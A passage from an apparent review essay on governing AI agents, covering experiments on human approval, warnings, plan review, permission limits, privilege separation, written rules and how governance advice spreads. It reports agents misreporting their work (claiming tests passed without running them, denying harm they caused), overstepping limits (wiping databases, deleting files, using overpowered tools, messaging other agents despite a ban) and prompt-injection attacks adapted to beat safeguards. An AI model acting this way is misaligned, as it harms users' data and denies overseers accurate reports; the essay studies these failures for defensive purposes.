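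Agents' closing reports also leave out most of what the agents did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared such reports with logs from public coding sessions and found that they mentioned about one action in eleven. Leaving out routine steps is reasonable, but in some reports the agent also claimed results without having taken the action that would produce them. One agent wrote that all tests had passed, although it had never run any. An approval request that repeats the agent's own summary can have the same fault.

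Salerno and colleagues suggest that requests should also show whether the user could recover from the action. The mail agent's request, for example, could include a note that the bank can't recall the payment. This would help people save their attention for decisions they can't undo, but Salerno and colleagues based the proposal on interviews and a survey and did not test it.

#### Displays that increase confidence

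In a later study with another 12 people, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster than with the usual log, but their overall accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few to rule out a useful gain in accuracy. The false confidence could still be harmful, because a manager who feels sure is unlikely to ask for a second check.

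Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found similar overconfidence among 36 people who checked a coding agent's work. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily found the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Many ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the problem. Activity during a review is therefore weak evidence that someone is reviewing well.

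#### Warnings and interruptions

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised, and later asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. Of those who saw a single warning at the start, 8.6% had, compared with 20% of those who saw a reminder beside every answer and 25% of those who got an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious.

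The alert helped most when the agent's work was easy to check. In a web search task, the share of participants who noticed a problem rose from 9.8% with the notice to 50% with the alert. When a mail agent leaked information and deleted the evidence, the share rose only from 9.3% to 15%.

These comparisons need caution because the paper reports the group sizes inconsistently, giving three groups of about 100 people in one place and groups of 183, 60 and 60 in another. If the second set is right, only about 20 people saw the alert in each task, and the 15% for the mail agent represents three people. In a real system, the alert would also appear only if software had already recognised the output as suspicious, which would not always happen.

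Warnings can also reassure people. Participants who missed the attack often trusted the agent more after seeing reminders or alerts, and one said the alert had improved their "overall sense of safety". Li and colleagues conclude that a warning should interrupt people and be easy to check. Their headline figures concern only how strongly the warning interrupts, but their results by task also support making it easy to check.

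Supervision helps against some manipulative website features. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied websites with such features, including hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for them when they supervised an agent. They often avoided them by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, which is safe but leaves the work undone. They also focused on the agent's actions and became more likely to miss manipulative features elsewhere on the page.

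### Asking less often

The case for fewer approval requests is strong but mostly indirect. Approval fatigue, the time it takes to read informative requests and users' habit of switching approval off all support it, but they don't establish how much harm a firm would prevent by asking 10 times instead of 100.

Yan's study partly tests whether removing harmless requests makes people stricter about the rest. People with automated review got 10 requests instead of 18, yet they approved a slightly larger share of the overreach (46.1% compared with 40.3%). This suggests that removing harmless requests does not automatically make people stricter, although the difference could easily be due to chance, and 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone.

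The timing of requests matters too. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, observed that people who find an agent's mistake follow the same sequence of checking the result, tracing the error, correcting it and having the agent redo everything after it. If each step of a 30-step task has a 2% chance of going wrong, the task has about a 45% chance of containing at least one mistake. When a mistake occurs at step 5, the agent must redo the 25 steps after it if the user checks only at the end, but only five if the user checks every 10 steps.

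Zhou and colleagues built a model that chooses checkpoints to minimise the total expected time, including the time spent checking. They then had 48 people supervise agents and fix their mistakes, both with these checkpoints and with a single check at the end. Compared with the single check, the checkpoints reduced the average time by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them.

This is evidence about efficiency, because the model assumes that the agent can redo its work. That assumption fails for irreversible actions, such as a payment to a thief, so the check has to come immediately before the action, even if a time-based schedule would put it elsewhere. The reasoning behind checklists that reserve approval for such actions is sound, but Zhou and colleagues did not test whether this prevents harm.

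### Approving a plan

Reviewing a plan before work starts would replace many small decisions with one larger one. Claude Code users often reject plans, which is a hopeful sign, but the experimental evidence is disappointing.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested 248 people who used an agent for everyday tasks such as banking and travel. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could correct its actions as it worked, and others could do both or neither. Three of the six plans were good and three were flawed. Among people who could not edit the plans, only about 13% said they distrusted a flawed one. One flawed plan combined two actions in a single step, and the agent missed a transaction every time.

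Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust more accurate. Their edits improved one flawed plan but made all three good plans worse on average, and they found the work more mentally demanding. The experiment measured whether the agent completed its task correctly, so it doesn't show whether people would notice a dangerous plan. They might find it easier to object to "delete all customer records" than to spot a missing detail. Still, a firm can't assume that someone who approves a plan has understood it.

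A good plan does not guarantee good actions. In one travel task, the plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Approving the plan would not have caught this mistake, because the agent made it later. When people could correct the agent while it worked, the share of correct results rose from 6% to 23%.

Agents also depart from their plans. In the 2,646 coding sessions where the agent stated a usable plan, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* found that agents abandoned about a quarter of the steps. Much of this was probably harmless, since sessions with larger departures were no more likely to need human correction. But the more an agent departed from its plan, the more its closing report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. A manager who approved the plan and then read only the report could easily conclude that the agent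 had followed the plan.

Plan review is a reasonable way to check that an agent has understood its task, but there is little evidence so far that it prevents harm. It would probably work better for plans that state consequences a person can verify. For example, an office manager could approve a list of 12 invoices, with amounts and account numbers taken from the firm's own records, and the payment software could refuse anything not on the list. The manager would then approve one request instead of 12, and the agent could not add another payment later.

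## Experiments on technical safeguards and written rules

A technical safeguard, such as payment software that refuses anything outside an approved list, does not weaken with repeated use or depend on the agent's decisions or the office manager's attention. A written rule such as "pay only approved invoices" works only if the agent follows it. Experiments on agents generally favour technical safeguards, but the results depend heavily on how the safeguard is built, and some written rules do much better than others.

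### Rebuilding the Replit deletion

Wang and colleagues tested safeguards on rebuilt versions of the incidents they had catalogued. ROGUE-AI is the name of their whole system, in which AI agents collect the reports and do most of the rebuilding. The Replit replication shows the steps:

1. An agent reduced the incident report to a causal claim, which blamed the database shared with the live site.
2. Another agent rebuilt the situation offline. During a freeze on changes, a user reports a broken search in a small application, and the project's documentation mentions the shared database. Running the tests wipes 1,206 records.
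3. The builder also made a matched control, in which the tests use a temporary database.
4. A model from a different company reviewed the work. Scripted agents then tried out both versions. A reckless one had to cause the harm in the rebuilt incident but not in the control, and a careful one had to cause none.
5. Current models attempted the task in both versions, normally three times each. Code then inspected the database to decide whether harm had occurred.

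Using code for the last step matters because agents' reports of their own actions are unreliable. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, left out or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

### How often current models repeat the mistakes

Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents this way. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.6-sol. The five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions.

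GPT-5.6-luna, for example, caused harm in 64 of 357 incident sessions (17.9%) and 1 of 549 control sessions (0.2%). The hazard's effect, the difference between the two rates, was 17.7 percentage points.

The rate of harm was low in the controls because the builders designed them so that even a reckless agent could not cause it. A temporary database, for example, has no live records to lose. The rate with the hazard present is more informative because it shows how much harm a firm could prevent by removing the hazard. In the Replit case, current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions, so separating the databases would prevent a likely accident.

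Models differed widely around that average. GPT-5.6-luna wiped nothing in 60 further sessions of the Replit replication. A firm that used only this model could conclude that its shared database was safe, then lose its records after switching to another model. Across all the replications, though, the choice among these five models explained only 2% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between the replications explained 75%. Removing hazards therefore looks more promising than choosing a safer model.

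Wang and colleagues also say they reproduced the reported harm in 89% of the replications, but this figure includes runs with older or weaker models and replications that the researchers changed after the first attempt. In the original runs, at least one of the five current models caused harm in 57 of the 108 replications, or 53%. Current models may no longer cause some of the accidents. For example, only an older model, Llama-3.1-8B, repeated the mistaken transfer of $441,000 in cryptocurrency.

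Simulated environments may also misstate the risk of real products, so the researchers ran ten of the replications in OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, with approval requests switched off. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, about as often as the same model did in the simulation. All the harm occurred in replications of one incident, in which the agent copied empty placeholders for files stored online and then deleted the originals.

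### Four kinds of safeguard

The researchers also ran about half of the replications with safeguards taken from the incident reports or the vendors' fixes. The table adds up the results for all five models. An allowlist is a list of permitted actions or destinations. Data-flow tracking records where each piece of information came from and restricts what the agent can do with it. For example, it could stop the mail agent from sending a contract to an address found in a stranger's message.

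| Safeguard | Sessions with harm | With harm after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Allowlists, narrow credentials, spending caps and similar checks | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Approval by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

The results for instructions varied most between models. With a safeguard of this type, GPT-5.6-luna caused no harm in 39 sessions, but Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 11 of 39 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 10 of 39. The instructions group also includes a model that monitors the agent's actions, so these results don't test written rules alone.

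The last column gives the results after the researchers adapted the scenarios to get around the safeguards. Many of the allowlists and similar checks failed, while data-flow tracking held up much better. So a firm should ask whether a vendor tested its product against attacks designed to beat it, or only against old ones.

The rows don't rank the safeguards fairly, because each kind ran on a different set of incidents, and some of those incidents might have caused little harm even without a safeguard. The zeros are also uncertain. Each model had only 27 sessions with the simulated user, and a model that caused no harm in any of them could still have a true harm rate of about 12%.

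One experiment compared two checks against the same type of incident. Agents learn what a tool does from a written description, which a supplier can change after a firm has approved the tool. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the software checked only the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it compared a digital fingerprint of the description with the approved version at every use. A firm with either check could truthfully tick "approved tools only", so that checklist item doesn't distinguish between them.

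#### The approver who never makes a mistake

The simulated user never got tired, always knew what the task needed, and approved only actions that the task asked for. Real people are very different, as the experiments on human approval showed. If an agent without safeguards causes harm in 33% of sessions, as DeepSeek-V4-Flash did, a perfect approver would reduce that to zero. An approver who stopped only 14% of the harmful actions, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, would leave it at about 28%.

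In the Replit case, a real approver would probably have seen only a routine-looking request to run the project's tests. The simulated-user result is therefore best read as an upper limit on what human approval could achieve.

Approval may also leave work undone. GPT-5.6-luna completed the task in 7 of 27 sessions with the simulated user (26%), compared with 94 of 234 without a safeguard (40%). Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent waited for confirmation or that the user refused a step the task needed. The other four models completed a larger share of tasks with approval than without it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, completed 22 of 27 with approval (81%) and 134 of 234 without (57%). Approval is unlikely to have made the models more capable, so the difference probably comes from the mix of tasks, and we can't tell from these figures how much work approval prevents.

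### Limiting what an agent can reach

The principle of least privilege has more direct tests. *PRISM* (2026) evaluated a method that removes tools and permissions an agent's tasks don't need. Agents with full access carried out at least one high-risk action in 58.2% of cases, compared with 6.1% for agents with trimmed permissions. The restricted agents also completed slightly fewer tasks, but that difference could be due to chance. Most of the remaining failures occurred in tasks that required permission to change data. An office's mail agent that pays invoices has the same problem, because it needs its payment tool to do its job.

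*INFUSE* (2026) had much less encouraging results with prompt injection. It tested two safeguards that restrict agents from outside the model, Progent and a version of CaMeL, on five models. Neither clearly reduced the number of successful attacks. With Progent, agents also completed 64% to 75% fewer useful tasks on three of the four models for which the researchers measured this. The researchers tested their own adaptations of both systems, so other versions might do better.

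Progent did help in the *PRISM* experiment, where it reduced the share of cases with a high-risk action to 20.5%. The two studies measure different things, which may explain part of the contrast. Removing unneeded tools prevents many risky actions, but an attacker can also misuse a permission that the task needs. Setup probably matters too. A firm that installs a permission system can't assume it will match the results of the developer's own tests.

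People may switch off a restriction that blocks too much. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that researchers have no agreed criteria for evaluating least privilege. It recommends measuring wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

#### Separating reading from acting

Another approach is to divide the work so that the agent that reads strangers' messages can't act on them. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) tested this with two agents that had separate tools. The agent that could act never saw the original messages. When the researchers replayed 649 attacks that had succeeded against a single agent, two (0.31%) still worked. With a single agent that received the messages in a fixed data format, 14.18% worked. Combining both measures stopped all of them.

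This is strong evidence that separation defeats attacks written for an undivided agent. Cheng and Tsao work for a security vendor, but the larger concern is that they chose attacks that had worked against the old design. An attacker who knew about the two agents would write different messages, and the adapted scenarios in the ROGUE-AI experiments show how much such changes can matter.

Later work supports separation on other tests. In *Twin Agent* (2026), one agent explores untrusted material and passes only short hints to another, which does the work. Attacks succeeded much less often, and the agents kept much of their usefulness. Allowing longer hints can make the agents more useful at the expense of some security. *Twin Agent* offers no guarantee against stronger attacks.

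CaMeL also keeps the user's commands apart from untrusted data and tracks where the data go. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL prevented far more attacks on AgentDojo, a standard set of injection tests, than filtering the agent's tools or marking untrusted text did. It reduced the number of completed tasks relatively little. The poor result in *INFUSE* is a reason to test such a system in its intended setting before relying on it.

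Separation is hardest to use when the agent's next step depends on what it reads. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 defences and found that most could not support such tasks and that 33 needed extra computing power. An agent that summarises newsletters can easily do without the power to act, but one that pays invoices has to take the amount from a supplier's message. Some information from outside the firm must therefore reach the payment step, though the firm can restrict that information to a few fields, such as the amount and the invoice number.

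### When written rules work

Nearly every firm can write rules quickly, but experiments have produced conflicting results on how much rules help, largely because they tested different kinds of rules in different situations.

#### Restating a rule or naming the hazard

Wang and colleagues tested rules under difficult conditions. For each model, they chose 7 to 11 replications in which it had caused harm in at least two of three sessions, then changed one thing at a time.

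| Change | Sessions with harm, range across models |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| Neutral note of the same length as the full warning | 83–98% |
| Rule restated in the user's message | 67–80% |
| Note stating the hazard but not its consequence | 58–82% |
| Warning that names the hazard and its consequence | At most 62%, and 1 of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| A safe method available but not mentioned in the task | 67–100% |
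| The safe method named in the task | 17–60% |

The warning worked better than a repeated rule, perhaps because it gave the agent information it had not worked out for itself. "Do not damage the live site" is little help to an agent that doesn't realise its tests will do so. In the Replit replication, the warning was that the tests would erase the live database. In 64 of 164 harmful sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent had already read something that revealed the hazard, but in none of the 164 did the agent mention the hazard before acting.

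However, someone must already know about the hazard to write such a warning. The researchers knew because they had built it. A firm that discovers its tests erase the live database should separate the tests from the database instead of adding a warning. Warnings are more useful for hazards that a firm can't remove, such as a bank's inability to recall a payment.

Some models also take harmful steps despite a warning. The researchers reran the harmful step in 208 sessions, with small changes to what the model had read. DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept taking the step in 22 of its 49 harmful sessions even with a warning immediately before it, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 15 of 49. Repeating the rule at least halved the harm in 32 of the 208 sessions, so it is occasionally worthwhile.

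#### The ban on messages

A rule can also fail when the agent has a strong reason to break it. Wang and colleagues recreated the first stage of the Hugging Face break-in, in which agents with impossible tasks began to exchange messages. Each of the 70 agents worked in a separate environment. Half could not finish their tasks because the key they needed had gone to another agent by mistake. A settings file listed a message board, and no rule forbade using it.

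Eleven of the 35 agents without a key posted a request for one. When the file listed a read-only page instead, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running. In a larger run, the researchers added a rule against messaging other agents, but 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway.

Despite the ban, 39 of 50 agents posted. That is a larger share than in the run without a rule, but the ban may not be the reason. The researchers had also added a sentence about scoring to the larger run, which may have given the agents more reason to seek help. Either way, the practical advice is to remove a shared service that agents should not use.

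#### Rules that set clear limits

Two experiments had better results with written instructions. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied overreach in ordinary tasks. In one task, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder, and a careless agent also deletes an old file with the only copy of some passwords. The researchers gave Claude Code 76 such tasks, with and without a statement of what the user had agreed to. When they removed the statement, overreach rose from 0% to 17.1% with the model GLM-4.6 and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

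The benefit may be much smaller on average. In a wider set of 500 tasks that varied in many other ways, the difference for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 points. Qu and colleagues consider the first set especially sensitive to the statement and the wider set the better guide to the average effect.

The software around the model made a larger difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of tasks in Claude Code but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, which is designed to ask before continuing. The two products also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of asking.

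The other experiment, reported in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), tested whether agents choose more powerful tools than they need. It used 544 tasks, each with three ordinary tools and three that were more powerful than necessary. For example, an agent could change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system or bypass that system's checks by writing directly to the database. Any of the six tools could do the job, but the ordinary ones failed temporarily on first use. Six of the eleven models switched to a more powerful tool too early in over 30% of tasks.

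Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, used the same tasks to test two remedies on eight models. One was an instruction to use the least powerful tool that would work and to retry after a failure. The other was a label on each tool showing how powerful it was. The gains were largest for Qwen3.5-397B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

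| What the agent received | Used a more powerful tool | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Neutral labels of the same length | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Labels showing each tool's power | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Instruction and labels showing power | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The instruction clearly helped, and labels made it more effective. On their own, the labels mostly led agents to try the ordinary tools first and then use a powerful one anyway. Even with both the instruction and the labels, this model used a powerful tool it didn't need in 39.3% of tasks. A firm that removed the powerful tools would reduce that to zero, and every task would still be possible.

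Removing the powerful tools would not guarantee that the agent finished its work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks without extra help. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, got three temporary errors and stopped. The instruction raised its completion rate to 32.0%, probably because it included advice to retry.

#### Pressure and missing facts

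A rule that works in a simple test can fail when the agent receives other information. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models choose a printer toner supplier. A regulation required a certified supplier, which would cost at least $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. When the instructions simply stated the requirement, ten of the models always complied.

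The researchers then told the models that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4 31B, while five models still complied every time. Telling an agent about a small fine can apparently lead it to treat the fine as a fee for breaking the rule. Pressure from managers to save money also caused many violations. Across all wordings and pressures, compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model. A firm should therefore test its rules under the deadlines and budget demands its agent will face at work.

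An agent may also break a rule because it can't see that the rule applies. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to share a folder with a new engineer. One of the three files in the folder contains confidential pay information, but nothing the agent can see marks it as restricted. Five models each broke company policy in 54 to 59 of 60 such risky cases.

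A rule against sharing restricted files would help little in that folder, because the agent can't identify the restricted file. Wu and Gong also tested software that checked each action against records of people, documents and permissions. It was correct in about 93% of cases, compared with 69% for software that checked only the content. They ran the test on a small simulated company with complete records, which few real firms have.

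### A safety lead among agents

Checklists advise firms to name someone responsible for each agent. The closest experiment concerns responsibility within a team of agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents, one project manager and eight programmers, all built on the same Claude model.

One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose between them. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' software caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's software did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and small for the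 remaining two.

Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program or fix the dangers they found, and each tended to keep to its own part of the work. The researchers then had the project manager make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file. Averaged across models, this raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification increased the gain to 32 points and made it more consistent. Neither making every agent responsible for safety nor having agents review one another's work reliably helped.

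The combination of a lead and a specification also worked best when teams built a news recommender, though it closed only part of the gap for one model. All the models came from Anthropic, so agents from other companies may behave differently.

The experiment is good evidence about how to organise agents, but it does not test naming a human owner. The safety lead was an agent that took part in the work, could inspect all of it and could repair what it found, whereas the owner in a checklist is a person who answers for an agent's actions and may never look at them. Srinivasan and colleagues found that about three quarters of the lead's benefit came with more testing, discovery and repair of dangers, none of which an owner does merely by being named in a register. The experiment suggests that a human owner would also need time and authority, but only a study with human owners could confirm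 that.

### Recommendations without an experiment

For six of the eleven common recommendations, no known experiment compares the harm agents cause with and without the measure. Studies of some of them may well exist, since the ROGUE-AI experiments cover only four kinds of safeguard and most of the other work concerns permissions or prompt injection.

| Recommendation | Closest experiment | Comparison still needed |
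|---|---|---|
| Assign autonomy levels or risk tiers | None | The same effort spent on safeguards with and without levels |
| Log and monitor actions | Automated review before an action | Harm with and without people who watch the logs |
| Have an emergency stop | Letting an agent give up an impossible task | Damage done before different kinds of stop take effect |
| Name an owner and keep an inventory | A safety lead among agents | Harm by agents with and without a human owner or a register |
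| Test before release | Rebuilt incidents, which can serve as tests | Later harm by agents released with and without the tests |
| Widen autonomy gradually | None | The same agent introduced in stages and all at once |

Some of these comparisons would be slow and expensive. To test the value of an inventory, researchers would need many firms and a reliable count of incidents at each. Trials of gradual release would have to last long enough for rare accidents to happen.

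Once the replications exist, running all of them on another model costs between $0.54 and $47, according to Wang and colleagues, so cost is less of a reason to skip tests before release. A firm could run them before and after each change of model. To learn whether the testing reduces harm, it would also need to record what happens after release.

An emergency stop would be easy to test. A firm could have its mail agent start deleting messages from a copy of a large inbox, then try to stop it halfway through. In some runs the firm would send the agent a message telling it to stop, and in others software would cut off the agent's access to the mailbox. Counting the messages deleted after each attempt would show which kind of stop works.

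## How the guidance spreads into practice

Most firms that run agents will never read the experiments, and many won't read the checklists either. They will get the advice from a law firm's summary, a vendor's webinar or a product's default settings, and it often changes before it reaches them.

### Why firms end up with similar rules

*The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000; first published in 1983) gave three reasons why organisations in the same field grow alike. The first is pressure from governments and others whose approval an organisation needs. The second is imitation, a standard response to uncertainty. The third is professional norms, because people with the same training take the same ideas to different employers. The office manager's firm, for example, might write a policy on agents because a large customer demands one, copy a competitor's policy, or hire a security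 manager who learned about such policies on a course.

Firms can adopt a policy for any of these reasons even if it doesn't work. But similar policies don't prove pressure or copying, since firms with the same problem may independently find the same good answer. Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying, because firms are less likely to make the same mistake independently.

Meyer and Rowan's *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony* (1977) argues that organisations need formal rules to look legitimate, but those rules can get in the way of the work, so organisations let practice diverge from them. This description is a good fit for the British hospitals that reported near-universal use of the surgical checklist while staff rarely followed its critical elements. It would also fit a firm with a strict approval policy and a manager who accepts every request.

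### Pressure from governments and customers

Singapore's framework is voluntary. IMDA's summary mostly describes what organisations "should" or "could" do, and calls the framework a living document. Withers' *Singapore's framework for agentic AI systems*, a law firm's summary, describes the same measures as ones that organisations "must implement". Mondaq republished it under the same title for a wider audience. Withers' wording may just be loose, but a client could conclude that the law requires every measure. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is more careful and describes the framework as guidance.

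Vendors can exaggerate legal pressure too. MintMCP's *Agentic AI Governance Framework* (2026), a post by a company that sells software for managing agents' connections to tools, warns of fines under the EU AI Act of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. It also states that the Act classifies most multi-step autonomous agents as high-risk. The Act reserves its highest fines for banned practices. It classifies systems mainly by their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, so taking several steps does not by itself make an agent high-risk.

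Customers may put more pressure on suppliers than legislators do. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has published its own classification of agents' autonomy for public bodies and other regulated customers, and it considers governance and auditability basic requirements for them. If a ministry adopted that classification, its suppliers might have to use it too, even if they had used another before.

Certification could turn voluntary advice into a condition of doing business, but schemes for agents are at an early stage. The Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA Research Publications* lists an assurance standard, released in November 2026, for agents that carry out penetration tests (simulated attacks on a client's systems). These agents are a small and unusually dangerous group, and certifiers would need agreed tests before they could assess ordinary office agents. When Singapore launched its framework,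 MDDI said that IMDA was also developing testing guidelines for agents. Until such tests exist, certifiers may be able to check little more than whether a firm has the right documents.

Insurers could have a similar influence. They already ask firms about network security and could easily add questions about agents. Judging from claims data on ordinary networks, they would learn little from asking only whether a firm has each safeguard.

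### The same people in different rooms

Professional norms probably explain much of the agreement between checklists. The second *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, July 2026) is a statement of AI safety research priorities by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents. Most of them, such as limiting an agent's access, keeping its actions traceable and being able to interrupt it, match recommendations on the main checklists. The ten do not include assigning autonomy levels or risk tiers.

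This agreement counts for less than the same conclusion from groups that had not been talking to one another. The contributors include staff of IMDA, which wrote Singapore's framework, of Knovel, which tested an agent for one of its case studies, and of IAPS, which published a field guide on governing agents. Others work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Summer Yue, whose own agent deleted her emails, is another contributor. The companion report also draws on existing government frameworks and on advice from developers. The contributors' agreement still deserves respect, because they know agents better than almost anyone.

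Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that the practices and evidence behind the ten principles "vary considerably in maturity". They consider some principles well established and describe multi-agent systems and agent supply chains as areas of continuing research. A consultant who copies the ten headings onto a slide loses that qualification and gives all ten the same authority.

#### How success stories get into a framework

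When IMDA published its framework in January, it invited case studies to show how firms could apply it, and MDDI asked for examples of responsible deployment. IMDA included such examples in the May version, and Baker McKenzie reported that they showed how organisations had applied the framework.

The invitation helps to explain why the case studies include so many savings and no rates of harm. A firm whose agent had deleted its records despite following the framework would have had little reason to reply. The evidence is also somewhat circular, because IMDA compiled the first version from practices at government agencies and leading companies. Examples of those practices four months later show that the framework describes what such organisations do, but not that other firms would be safer if they did the same.

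#### Official and unofficial research

The Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA Research* describes the organisation's research as "vendor-neutral and consensus driven", but vendors paid for the surveys discussed earlier and helped write the questions. The Alliance also has a site for papers that it marks as unofficial, AI-assisted research without official review. Citing one of these papers as the Alliance's position would wrongly imply that its members had reached a consensus.

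The main problem with such papers is the lack of review, not the use of AI. Reid and colleagues also used AI tools, but they checked the results themselves. An unreviewed paper may be just as accurate, but its readers have to check it, and many won't because the Alliance's name on the site suggests that someone already has. The label also helps only readers who see it, and other documents that quote the paper may leave it out.

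### Three ideas on the move

Comparing documents side by side shows what gets lost when one author borrows from another. The three ideas below are a scale of autonomy levels, a three-tier scheme and a forecast.

#### Five levels become four

In the first version of its framework, IMDA reduced Feng and colleagues' five user roles to four, dropping the consultant role without explaining why. It referred readers to the institute that had published their paper.

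The missing role, the consultant, was useful because a consultant supplies knowledge that the agent lacks. If the mail agent finds two conflicting invoices and asks the office manager what the firm had agreed with the supplier, the manager can't just click "accept" and has to think about the payment to reply. IMDA's remaining roles include shared work and approval but nothing between them, so a firm that uses them may not consider an agent that leads the work but asks people about what it doesn't know.

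IMDA also changed the collaborator's role. For Feng and colleagues, the collaborator plans the work with the agent, while the approver only confirms consequential actions. In IMDA's version, both users approve actions, but the agent asks the collaborator more often. It asks the collaborator about significant steps, such as any payment, and the approver only about critical ones, such as a payment above a set amount.

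The framework improved on the original in one respect, by pairing the roles with the range of actions an agent can take (its "action-space"), which Feng and colleagues had left out.

Enterprise AI World's trade column *AI Governance in the Age of Agentic AI* then reduced an agent's risk to two factors, action-space and autonomy, so an agent with few tools and close human oversight counts as low-risk. IMDA's summary lists both as examples of risk factors and adds whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions. A mail agent that can only send messages, each of which a manager approves, would be low-risk by the column's rule, although it could send a customer's account details to a stranger and nobody could recall them. The rule also assumes that close oversight works, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

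Liu and colleagues used the levels differently in ARC, where the top level alone makes an agent high-risk. The levels originally described the user's role, but within about a year they were being used to measure danger, without a study linking the two.

#### Three tiers with several meanings

MintMCP recommends a "3-tiered" framework that it says the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) introduced and Singapore later detailed. Singapore's framework has four dimensions instead of tiers: assessing and limiting risks, making people accountable, technical safeguards, and responsible use by end users.

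Jones, Domin and Gentile (2025) presented a three-tier framework in *AI governance in the agentic era*, an IAPP web conference in September 2025. One speaker worked for the IAPP, another was a vice president at HCLTech, the technology company that sponsored the event, and the third managed an AI governance product at IBM. Viewers could count the session towards their continuing professional education, which is a very direct way for a sponsor's framework to become part of a profession's training.

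MintMCP's post probably relied on Domin's article of the same title, *AI governance in the agentic era*. Both open with a survey by IBM and Morning Consult in which 99% of 1,000 enterprise AI developers said they were exploring or developing agents, but MintMCP's post applies the 99% to "enterprise developers" in general. This small change matters because people who build AI are much more likely than other programmers to be working on agents.

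The IAPP did not present the ideas in the series as its own policy. An editor's note to a preview, *AI governance in the agentic era*, describes the organisation as "policy neutral", says it publishes contributed opinion, and discloses that HCLTech co-sponsored the series. Crediting the scheme to the IAPP alone makes a sponsor's proposal look like the professional body's own view.

Other companies use three tiers, though not always the same ones. Captain Compliance's *Privacy Challenges of Agentic AI* uses tiers close to those in the web conference. Dataiku's *New approach to agent governance* divides governance by level of management. *Why AI agent governance must be adaptive and how to enable it*, from the consultancy Reply, sorts agents by colour and credits Gartner.

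| Publication | What the tiers are |
|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Foundational, risk-based and societal guardrails |
| MintMCP | Baseline safeguards, risk-based safeguards, and compliance |
| Captain Compliance | The second is risk-based, and the third is societal, ethical and regulatory |
| Dataiku | Strategic, tactical and operational governance |
| Reply | Green, yellow and red agents |

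Two managers who both say they follow "the three-tier framework" may therefore follow very different practices. MintMCP's post even uses "tier" in two ways. In most of the post, a tier is a layer of safeguards, and every agent needs the first one. In the FAQ at the end, tiers correspond to classes of agent, so low-risk agents need only the first tier and high-risk agents need the third.

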